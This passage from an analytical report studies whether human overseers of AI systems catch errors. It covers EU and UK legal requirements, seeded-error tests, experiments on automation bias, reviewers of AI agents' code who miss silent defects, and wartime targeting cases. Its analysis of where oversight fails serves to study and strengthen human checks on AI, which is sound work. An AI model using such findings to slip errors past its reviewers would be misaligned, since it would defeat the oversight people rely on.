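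AESIA wants providers and deployers to check after training whether people have absorbed it, and to pay particular attention when a new version of the system arrives. It also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can see how people respond. In one of its examples, a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The deployer would use the mode before release and as part of training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one.

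This is the most useful suggestion in the guide because it tests what people do rather than what training they have attended. AESIA presents it as a remedy for automation bias, but a doctor who has to supply the correct dose is checking an output. She could fail because she trusts the pump too much, lacks medical knowledge, or doesn't know that its sensor is faulty. The hospital would need to respond differently to each. AESIA does not suggest how many errors to plant or how many a doctor should catch.

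### Checklists and empirical tests

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* addresses the choice between documents and performance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), two researchers and an official of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, expected methods of checking compliance to fall between simple checklists and empirical tests of whether oversight works. Their sample checklist items closely follow the wording of Article 14. The table applies both methods to the nurse.

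| Requirement | Checklist item | Empirical test | How she could pass the first and fail the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Someone has told her about it | Observe whether she accepts wrong rankings | She remembers the warning but follows the list when she is busy |
| Understanding of limits | She has had adequate training | Observe whether she sets aside the ranking for small children | She has forgotten the weakness since the course |
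| Ability to stop the system | There is a stop button | Observe whether she stops it when it malfunctions | She does not recognise the malfunction |

Checklists are cheap, and an auditor can apply the same one to many hospitals. Langer and colleagues warn that checklists may lead everyone to assume that oversight is effective without ensuring that it is. It is also hard to decide when a list is complete, since one could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

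Empirical tests address the main weakness of checklists but have their own problems. They require people who know how to run and interpret user studies, and a small company may have none. A result from one hospital may not apply to another. Someone has to decide whether to repeat the test after each update or change of staff. Some things are also hard to measure. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs an overseer should have rejected.

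The three also say that without testable standards, companies cannot be sure whether they comply, yet almost any arrangement could count as compliant because a company can justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test where a checklist gives unclear results. That would not have led to a test in the nurse's case, because her hospital's paperwork was clear. It would be better to test where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, which is also where Wojdyło would require a human to look at each case. By that standard, emergency triage needs an empirical test, unlike a tool that suggests meeting times.

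### A seeded-error test for the nurse

A test for the nurse could replay past nights on the screen she uses at work. The hospital would choose patients whose real condition doctors later established. Testers would correct the system's own mistakes, then plant new ones by moving some seriously ill patients too far down the list. Planting 20 errors across seven nights of 40 patients each would make errors about as common as in the earlier example, where the system misjudged 14 of 200 patients. At a minute per patient, the test would take nearly five hours, which the hospital could spread over several shifts.

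The planted errors should differ in what it takes to catch them, so that the result shows which kind of understanding is missing.

| Planted error | Number | What she needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A seriously ill small child with a low rank | 7 | Knowledge of limits |
| A seriously ill adult with a middle rank and the grey symbol | 4 | Reading an output |
| A seriously ill adult with a low rank and no warning | 9 | Checking an output, from the recorded symptoms and measurements |

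Before using the test, the hospital should give experienced clinicians the same records without the rankings. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable as well as on the overseer's ability. If no clinician can tell from the record that a patient is seriously ill, the case doesn't belong in the test. Testers also have to count the changes that make the ranking worse, because a nurse who moved everyone to the top of the list would catch all 20 errors but make the list useless.

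Neither AESIA nor Article 14 sets a pass mark. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a defensible mark should be based on harm too. One reasonable demand is that the nurse and the system together do no worse than the triage they replaced. Let *E* be the number of patients per day whom the system seriously misjudges, and *B* the number whom nurses used to misjudge with a conventional triage scale. Let *F* be the number whom the nurse puts in the wrong place by changing a correct rank. If she catches a share *d* of the system's errors, the number of patients left in the wrong place is (1 − *d*)*E* + *F*. This is no greater than *B* if

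*d* ≥ 1 − (*B* − *F*)/*E*.

In the example, *E* is 14. Suppose *B* was 6 and the nurse adds one error a day. Then *d* must be at least 1 − 5/14, or 64 per cent, so the nurse must catch at least 9 of the 14.

The pass mark on a short test has to be higher than that, because luck affects the score. A nurse who really catches 64 per cent of errors would catch about 13 of 20 on average. To keep the chance of passing a nurse at that minimum to 5 per cent or less, the hospital has to require 17 out of 20, which she would reach about 4 per cent of the time. But a good nurse who really catches 85 per cent would then fail about one time in three. Planting more errors would make both mistakes rarer but lengthen the test. The hospital could also pool the results of ten nurses with ten errors each, and a pass mark of 73 out of 100 would then be enough. The pooled result would show whether oversight works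 in the department, but not whether an individual nurse has the competence that Article 26 requires.

A stricter pass mark is reasonable for the eleven errors that the instructions warn about, because she can catch them without diagnosing anyone. She only needs to remember two facts about the system and send the patient to a doctor. If she misses more than one of these errors, the hospital should remind her of the system's limits before her next shift.

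The formula works only if someone has measured *E*, and it doesn't help if the system is very good. If the system alone made four serious errors a day and conventional triage made six, the required share would be negative. The nurse would meet the requirement even if she caught no errors, so the hospital would need some other justification for her role.

A pass is also weaker evidence than a fail, because the nurse knows she is being tested and will probably look harder than she would in the tenth hour of a night shift. But she can't examine a patient in a recording, so the test may understate what she would find at the bedside. The hospital should repeat the test some months after training and after each new version of the system, when her knowledge is most likely to have faded or become outdated.

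### Has a person really been involved?

Authorities and courts have already used data protection law to judge whether a person's part in an automated decision was real. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. Organisations therefore have a reason to put an employee somewhere in the process and argue that the decision was not solely automated.

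In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatic results without any real influence on them. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

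The guidelines mostly require one of the five kinds of understanding, the ability to check an output. A bank employee who sees only a credit score cannot consider all the relevant data, even if she knows the score's weaknesses well. The guidelines do not expressly require knowledge of the system's limits, although an authority could treat it as part of competence. Nothing in them suggests that the reviewer must know how the model works.

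In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their part had been much more than symbolic. In effect, Uber had to show what its reviewers had contributed, and a record that someone had approved each case was not enough.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only produced the number and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led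 to a refusal almost every time.

The judgment does not set out what a bank employee has to understand, but it implies that her presence changes little if she has nothing to weigh against the score. One of the Court's reasons for applying Article 22 to SCHUFA was that a bank generally lacks the information needed to explain how the score came about. The same problem arises in the chain from provider to overseer, where the person nearest the decision knows least about the system.

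How often a reviewer agrees with a system is useful evidence but can mislead. If a system is right in 98 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer who catches both errors agrees with it 98 times, and one who approves everything agrees 100 times. Those rates are too close to distinguish the two reviewers in a small sample. A seeded-error test would distinguish them quickly, because the careful reviewer would reject most of the planted errors and the other would accept them all.

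Article 22 may also be a problem for the hospital, even with a competent overseer on duty. In Baum and Laux's terms, the nurse is a switch, and the ranking takes effect unless she changes it. If she looks closely at five of the forty patients, the hospital can argue that a human was involved in those five rankings. That is hard to argue for the other 35, and the authorities' guidelines treat access to health services as a significant effect. The hospital might need to rely on one of the exceptions for those 35 patients.

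Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A minister can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

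The Act does not define "meaningful" by what the reviewer understands, but it does require a person to be involved in taking the decision, so a manager who looks at a sample of refusals a month later should not count. The Act also relaxes the restrictions on automated decisions that do not use particularly sensitive data, provided that organisations offer safeguards such as human intervention on request. More decisions can therefore be made without a reviewer, and for those the word "meaningful" matters less than it would have under the old rule. EU law may also change, as Arthur Cox reports that the Council has agreed its position on a proposal to simplify the EU's data protection rules.

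### What the affected person needs to know

A person affected by a decision is also entitled to an explanation, which is different from the understanding a reviewer needs. The Court of Justice described this explanation in its February 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

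If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. VDE also treats this explanation as separate from the information that the AI Act requires providers to give deployers.

The explanation is meant to let the customer contest the decision. If the operator tells her that two unpaid bills counted against her and that she would have passed with one, she knows what to dispute. She does not need to know how often the system is wrong about other people, but the employee who reviews her complaint does. If the system often attributes bills to the wrong person after a change of address, the employee should know that and check the addresses first. He also needs access to the original records. Without them, he could repeat the explanation to her but could not find out whether the bills were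 hers.

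## What experiments and wartime practice show about overseers

Rules on human oversight assume that people with the right information, training and authority will notice when a system goes wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents that rely on this assumption for public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

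Some of these documents rely heavily on human discretion. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county said the tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing, provided that judges exercise discretion over each score. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's objection that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Many experiments now bear on that assumption.

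### How people with AI compare with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The results below are in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A value of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

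| People with AI, compared with | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Combining them improved results where people alone were better than the AI, and reduced accuracy where the AI was better.

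One of the pooled papers shows the pattern clearly because its tasks used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When they had to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In terms of the five kinds of understanding, a person who can check an output benefits more from the system.

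On average, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance. This is a problem for the AI Act and the Spanish guide to human oversight, which both rely partly on helping people interpret outputs. But the effects varied greatly between experiments, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm.

In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the officer does with each proposed target. The findings apply less well to the nurse, who first has to notice that a ranking deserves attention, because few of the experiments tested that.

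Vaccaro and colleagues also used a demanding standard. They measured "synergy", where the person and the system together outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish synergy from two other things that effective oversight might mean: taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. An overseer could catch many errors and still fail the synergy test by also overruling correct outputs.

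The pooled results do not show that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues conclude. When the AI outperformed people, people gained more from using it (*g* = 0.74 over people alone), though they still did worse than the AI alone. A hospital that replaced a weak system with a strong one could see its nurses' results improve, yet still get worse results than the new system would produce without them.

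### Overseers who knew about the bias

An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes close to testing whether overseers catch more errors when they are told about a system's weaknesses. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

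About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. These professionals therefore knew the system's relevant limitation and could see how it affected each grade.

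The professionals relied on the generic AI's grades as much as on the fair AI's. Those who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice. People overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, which is not the kind of correction the AI Act is meant to produce.

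EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team's summary of the work, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the experiment is weaker evidence about understanding than it looks. The researchers paid participants for picking productive applicants but not for avoiding discrimination, and the generic models were more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91 per cent against about 85 for the fair ones. Even a banker who fully understood the bias therefore had a financial reason to go along with it.

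Interviews with 13 participants are consistent with this. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. These overseers lacked a reason to act on what they knew. An instruction such as "ignore the grade if gender has changed it" might have helped more than a better explanation, though the experiment did not test such an instruction.

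In another experiment, which *BiasLab* (2026) summarises, people followed a biased system much more closely. When a racially biased hiring AI gave them recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. Human decision-makers did not remove the bias in either experiment.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

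Medicine allows cleaner tests of error detection, because researchers can choose cases with known answers and plant wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

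| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary results would have had little idea who could catch a mistake. The most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, though still less than half the time. Their advantage cannot have come from knowing the system's limits, because the researchers had made up the suggestions and no real system produced them. The experienced radiologists were better at checking a suggestion against the image.

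The figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic, because participants saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged trust, before a set in which nearly a third were wrong. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same effect in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were with no support.

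Language models can argue fluently for a wrong answer. This could plausibly make doctors more likely to accept mistakes, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. Researchers have more often compared doctors with and without a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

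The doctors had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. This is underuse, the opposite of automation bias. A different randomised trial, described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, found significant automation bias among physicians using a language model, even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested a model that made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient, also reports signs of overreliance. These results are compatible, because doctors who cannot tell when to rely on a model can follow it too much in some cases and too little in others.

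### Overseeing agents that work through long tasks

In most of the older experiments, people accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time. An AI agent carries out a whole task, such as writing and running a program, and its overseer may have to find one bad step among dozens. Studies from 2026 suggest that people find this difficult and often don't realise that they have failed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's output was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect, where the program appeared to work but was wrong. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others had the evidence but misinterpreted it. Running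 the program once and seeing a sensible number is a generic check. To expose a silent defect, a person has to think of an input for which the defective program would give a different answer from a correct one, and that takes some idea of how the program might be wrong.

A full record of an agent's actions does not ensure that overseers catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. With a conventional display, which listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way, participants missed small errors that had a large impact. The researchers then designed an interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

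Experts also miss errors when working on their own subject. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three experiments at an X-ray facility in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12 per cent of the specialised agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. These figures reflect more than human ability, because the agents also corrected themselves and one another, and may have fixed many errors before a person could see them. The human often needed scientific judgement, or a look at the plots of the results, to catch an error. A person in this position is a useful check but could not be the only one.

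### Trust, understanding and error detection

People who favour explanations often combine three claims with very different support: that an explanation makes a system understandable, that someone who understands the system will trust it appropriately, and that such a person will catch its mistakes.

There is reasonable evidence that explanations can raise trust. The interface that displayed an agent's assumptions made people more confident but not more accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent findings that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. This happens often enough that a hospital should not treat its nurses' confidence as a sign that they understand the system.

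It is less clear whether explanations improve understanding. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict what a system will do in new cases, with and without having seen its explanations. Most of the experiments here recorded people's decisions instead, and a decision can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to understanding the system. The indirect evidence is mixed. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw exactly how gender affected each grade and presumably understood it, whereas some of the people checking the programming agent misread the evidence they had. A simple explanation of a simple system probably improves understanding, but people may not understand a summary of an agent's forty steps.

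The last claim, that understanding raises error detection, depends on the kind of understanding. It holds for the kind used to check an output. The experienced radiologists caught more wrong suggestions, and the people who were good at recognising birds made better use of the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which simulated breast-imaging decisions made with a language model, found that the odds of automation bias among doctors with more radiology training were about a tenth of those among doctors with less. Only 20 residents took part, and they read written case descriptions rather than images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

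The evidence that overseers benefit from knowing how a system works is much weaker. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of how an algorithm worked and used it over several rounds, but still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

Both sets of rules rely on overseers knowing a system's limits, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence about the effect of that knowledge. The Commission's experiment gave people this knowledge but no reason to use it, and the radiologists did not have it. Knowing about the weakness with small children would presumably help the nurse, but nobody has shown how often nurses on a busy night would act on such knowledge.

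### Knowing about AI in general

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns a broader kind of knowledge, general AI literacy. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the effect of such literacy on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

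Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI by their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, a short introductory course could make staff rely on AI more before further learning made them rely on it less.

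The curve supports that warning only tentatively. The figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. The upper end of the curve is based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study also compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone, and people who seek out knowledge about AI may already be more independent-minded.

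### Patriot, Gaza and Iran

Researchers running a laboratory experiment know which advice was wrong, but in war it can take an official inquiry to establish that, and sometimes nobody ever does. The Patriot accidents of 2003 are among the better documented cases. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

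A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, confirmed that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. In the United States, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that operators had learned to trust the system's software. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their training had not prepared them for how the system could be wrong.

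People have also killed civilians by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgement instead. Training crews only to distrust their systems would make such accidents more likely.

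The evidence from Gaza is more contested. Israeli forces are known to have used a system called Gospel and another called Lavender, which searched large databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, alleged that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met its criteria.

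Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of officers deciding within seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. No public inquiry has established how long officers took or what they looked at.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem moves up the chain of command. Suppose a system gives each person a score, and a commander lowers the score at which someone counts as a target. The officers who review the proposed targets may follow every step of the procedure and still approve many more non-combatants, because more of the people they see were wrongly marked. The commander who set the threshold is then the person who most needs to anticipate the effects, and a rule about how long officers must look at each file would not apply to that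 decision.

In the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that information that used to take hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes, and that American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before 2026, an American corps using Maven with 20 people had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, each person using Maven handled about 100 times as many as each person in the 2003 cell.

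American policy requires human oversight of the use of force, and a human may well have approved every strike. The reports on speed and numbers do not show how often officers rejected a proposed target, or whether they were right to. A faster system could give officers more time to examine each proposal, or it could give them more proposals with the same few minutes for each.

### Can training and interfaces close the gap?

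Many researchers and officers would attribute these failures to poor preparation and say that people can learn to oversee AI well. Oversight does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine article mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time, child welfare workers who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice, and users who easily spotted chatbots' errors. In each case, the person probably could see the problem directly or knew something the system did not.

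The most relevant evidence on training comes from West Point, the US Army's academy, where Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the aircraft test that Horowitz and Kahn had used. They ran the test in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other group. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and AI background, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the others.

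That is a large difference, and Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign that military education and exposure to AI can help, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The result calls for caution because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and the comparison group had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets also had more reason to trust their own judgement, since they correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while the comparison group identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

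The cadets also changed their answers about half as often overall, whoever advised them. Some of their resistance to bad advice may therefore have been a general reluctance to change their minds. Both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate (44.4 and 45.1 per cent). In the statistical model, neither a person's AI background nor their practice score predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets made a difference, but the data do not show that it was what they had learned about AI.

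One result is more encouraging for those who write instructions and design training. The cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group made almost no distinction between the two. In this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not improve anyone's score. In real life paying attention to such descriptions should help, and overseers need this habit to use a provider's test results.

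The evidence for better interfaces is thinner. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows that a good design can save time, which helps a nurse with forty patients if she spends it examining them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried to help people judge answers from an AI they knew to be usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, some participants first had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Overall, the paper concludes that it is difficult to give such judges meaningful help. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias get people to verify the output independently. That fits the results from radiology, but it also means that these designs work only for people who are able to check the output.

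A proper test of the reply would randomly assign nurses or soldiers to ordinary training or to training on one system's known failures, such as the false alarms that the Patriot crew had not learned to recognise. Some months later, both groups would take a seeded-error test that included both those failures and others the training had not covered. If the specially trained group caught more of the failures it had learned about, that would show that knowing a system's limits is useful. If it also caught more of the others, that would show that the training had improved people's ability to check, which the West Point comparison cannot establish.

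## When the system is right more often than its overseer

Better training may help overseers catch more errors, but the systems they oversee are improving too. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the irony that developers often build AI systems to outperform human experts, and those same experts then oversee them. If the nurse is wrong more often than the triage system, her power to change its ranking could leave patients worse off. That depends on how often she overrides the system when it is wrong and how often she does so when it is right.

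### When overriding helps

The derivation below is this report's own, though it needs only elementary probability and has close relatives in published work. Suppose the triage system gives one of two answers for each patient, "urgent" or "can wait", and is right with probability *p*. The nurse overrides a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it and overriding a right answer always spoils it. The share of patients who end up with the right answer is therefore

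*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *pf*.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her overrides improve on the system only if (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *pf*, which means that

*h*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side measures how selective she is, and the right side is the odds that the system is right. At *p* = 0.90, she must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The threshold rises to 49 at 0.98 and 999 at 0.999. With more than two possible answers, the condition is stricter because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

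Suppose she overrides half of the wrong answers and 4 per cent of the right ones, so *h*/*f* is 12.5. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

| System alone | Where she overrides | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | System with the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | Anywhere | 50 | 36 | 91.4% right |
| 98% right | Anywhere | 10 | 39 | 95.1% right |
| 99.9% right | Anywhere | 0.5 | 40 | 96.0% right |
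| 98% right | Only among 50 patients of a known kind, who include all 20 errors | 10 | 1 | 98.9% right |

This nurse no longer improves results once the system is right more than about 92.6 per cent of the time. The triage system in the earlier examples, which misjudged 14 of 200 patients and so was right 93 per cent of the time, is slightly past that point. Patients do better when she oversees a 98 per cent system than a 90 per cent one, but they would do better still if she left the 98 per cent system alone. Parliament proposed an exception to Article 14 that would have covered this situation, but it was not adopted.

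### Knowing where the errors are

In the last row of the table, the nurse's medical skill and the system are the same as before, but she has learned that all the system's errors concern one kind of patient, such as small children. She accepts the system's answers for everyone else. The system is right about only 30 of those 50 children, so *p* among them is 0.6 and she needs a ratio of just 1.5.

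Here *p* should be the system's accuracy in the cases where the overseer intervenes, which can be far below its overall accuracy. Knowing the system's limits therefore remains useful even when a general ability to check its outputs no longer is. But this knowledge has to be fairly precise. If the nurse could only narrow the 20 errors down to a group of 270 patients, she would correct 10 answers and make 10 correct ones wrong.

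She still needs some ability to check the system's answers, or a doctor who can check them for her. If she reversed the system's answer for all 50 children, she would correct 20 errors but introduce 30 new ones.

The same reasoning gives a more favourable result for the officer. The targeting software classifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly, but the officer sees only the vehicles it flags, and among those *p* is only about 0.16. Even an officer who refused flags at random would therefore prevent more errors than they caused. High overall accuracy is not a reason to remove a human who reviews only the doubtful part of a system's output.

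### When a missed error costs more

For most overseers, one kind of error does more harm than the other. If leaving a wrong answer in place does five times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the required ratio falls to a fifth, which is 1.8 at *p* = 0.90, 9.8 at 0.98 and about 200 at 0.999. At 98 per cent accuracy, the nurse's 10 corrections now prevent as much harm as 50 spoiled answers would cause. She spoils only 39, so her overrides help even without knowledge of the weak group. Her break-even point rises from 92.6 to 98.4 per cent, but if the system is more accurate than that, her overrides still do more harm than good.

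The five-to-one ratio is realistic for the nurse only when she moves patients up the list. Wrongly moving up a man with a sprained wrist delays others by a few minutes, but wrongly moving down a man with a heart attack causes the harm she is there to prevent. For the officer, approving a wrong flag may kill the people in a lorry, and refusing a correct one lets a launcher escape. Accuracy figures can't settle the moral and legal question of how many escapes must be prevented to justify one such death.

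### Sensitivity and willingness to override

Signal detection theory studies how people tell a signal from background noise. If the signal is an error by the system, *h* is the overseer's hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias, which is how much evidence the overseer wants before reporting an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliable error detection, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and bias.

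The distinction matters because *h* and *f* usually rise together. Suppose a course on automation bias makes the nurse readier to override the system but no better at spotting its errors. In the theory's standard model, catching 60 per cent of errors instead of 50 would also mean overriding 6.7 per cent of right answers instead of 4. With a system that is 98 per cent right, she would correct 2 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients but overturn about 27 more right ones. Accuracy alone may not reveal such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs can produce equal performance while leading people to demand different amounts of evidence.

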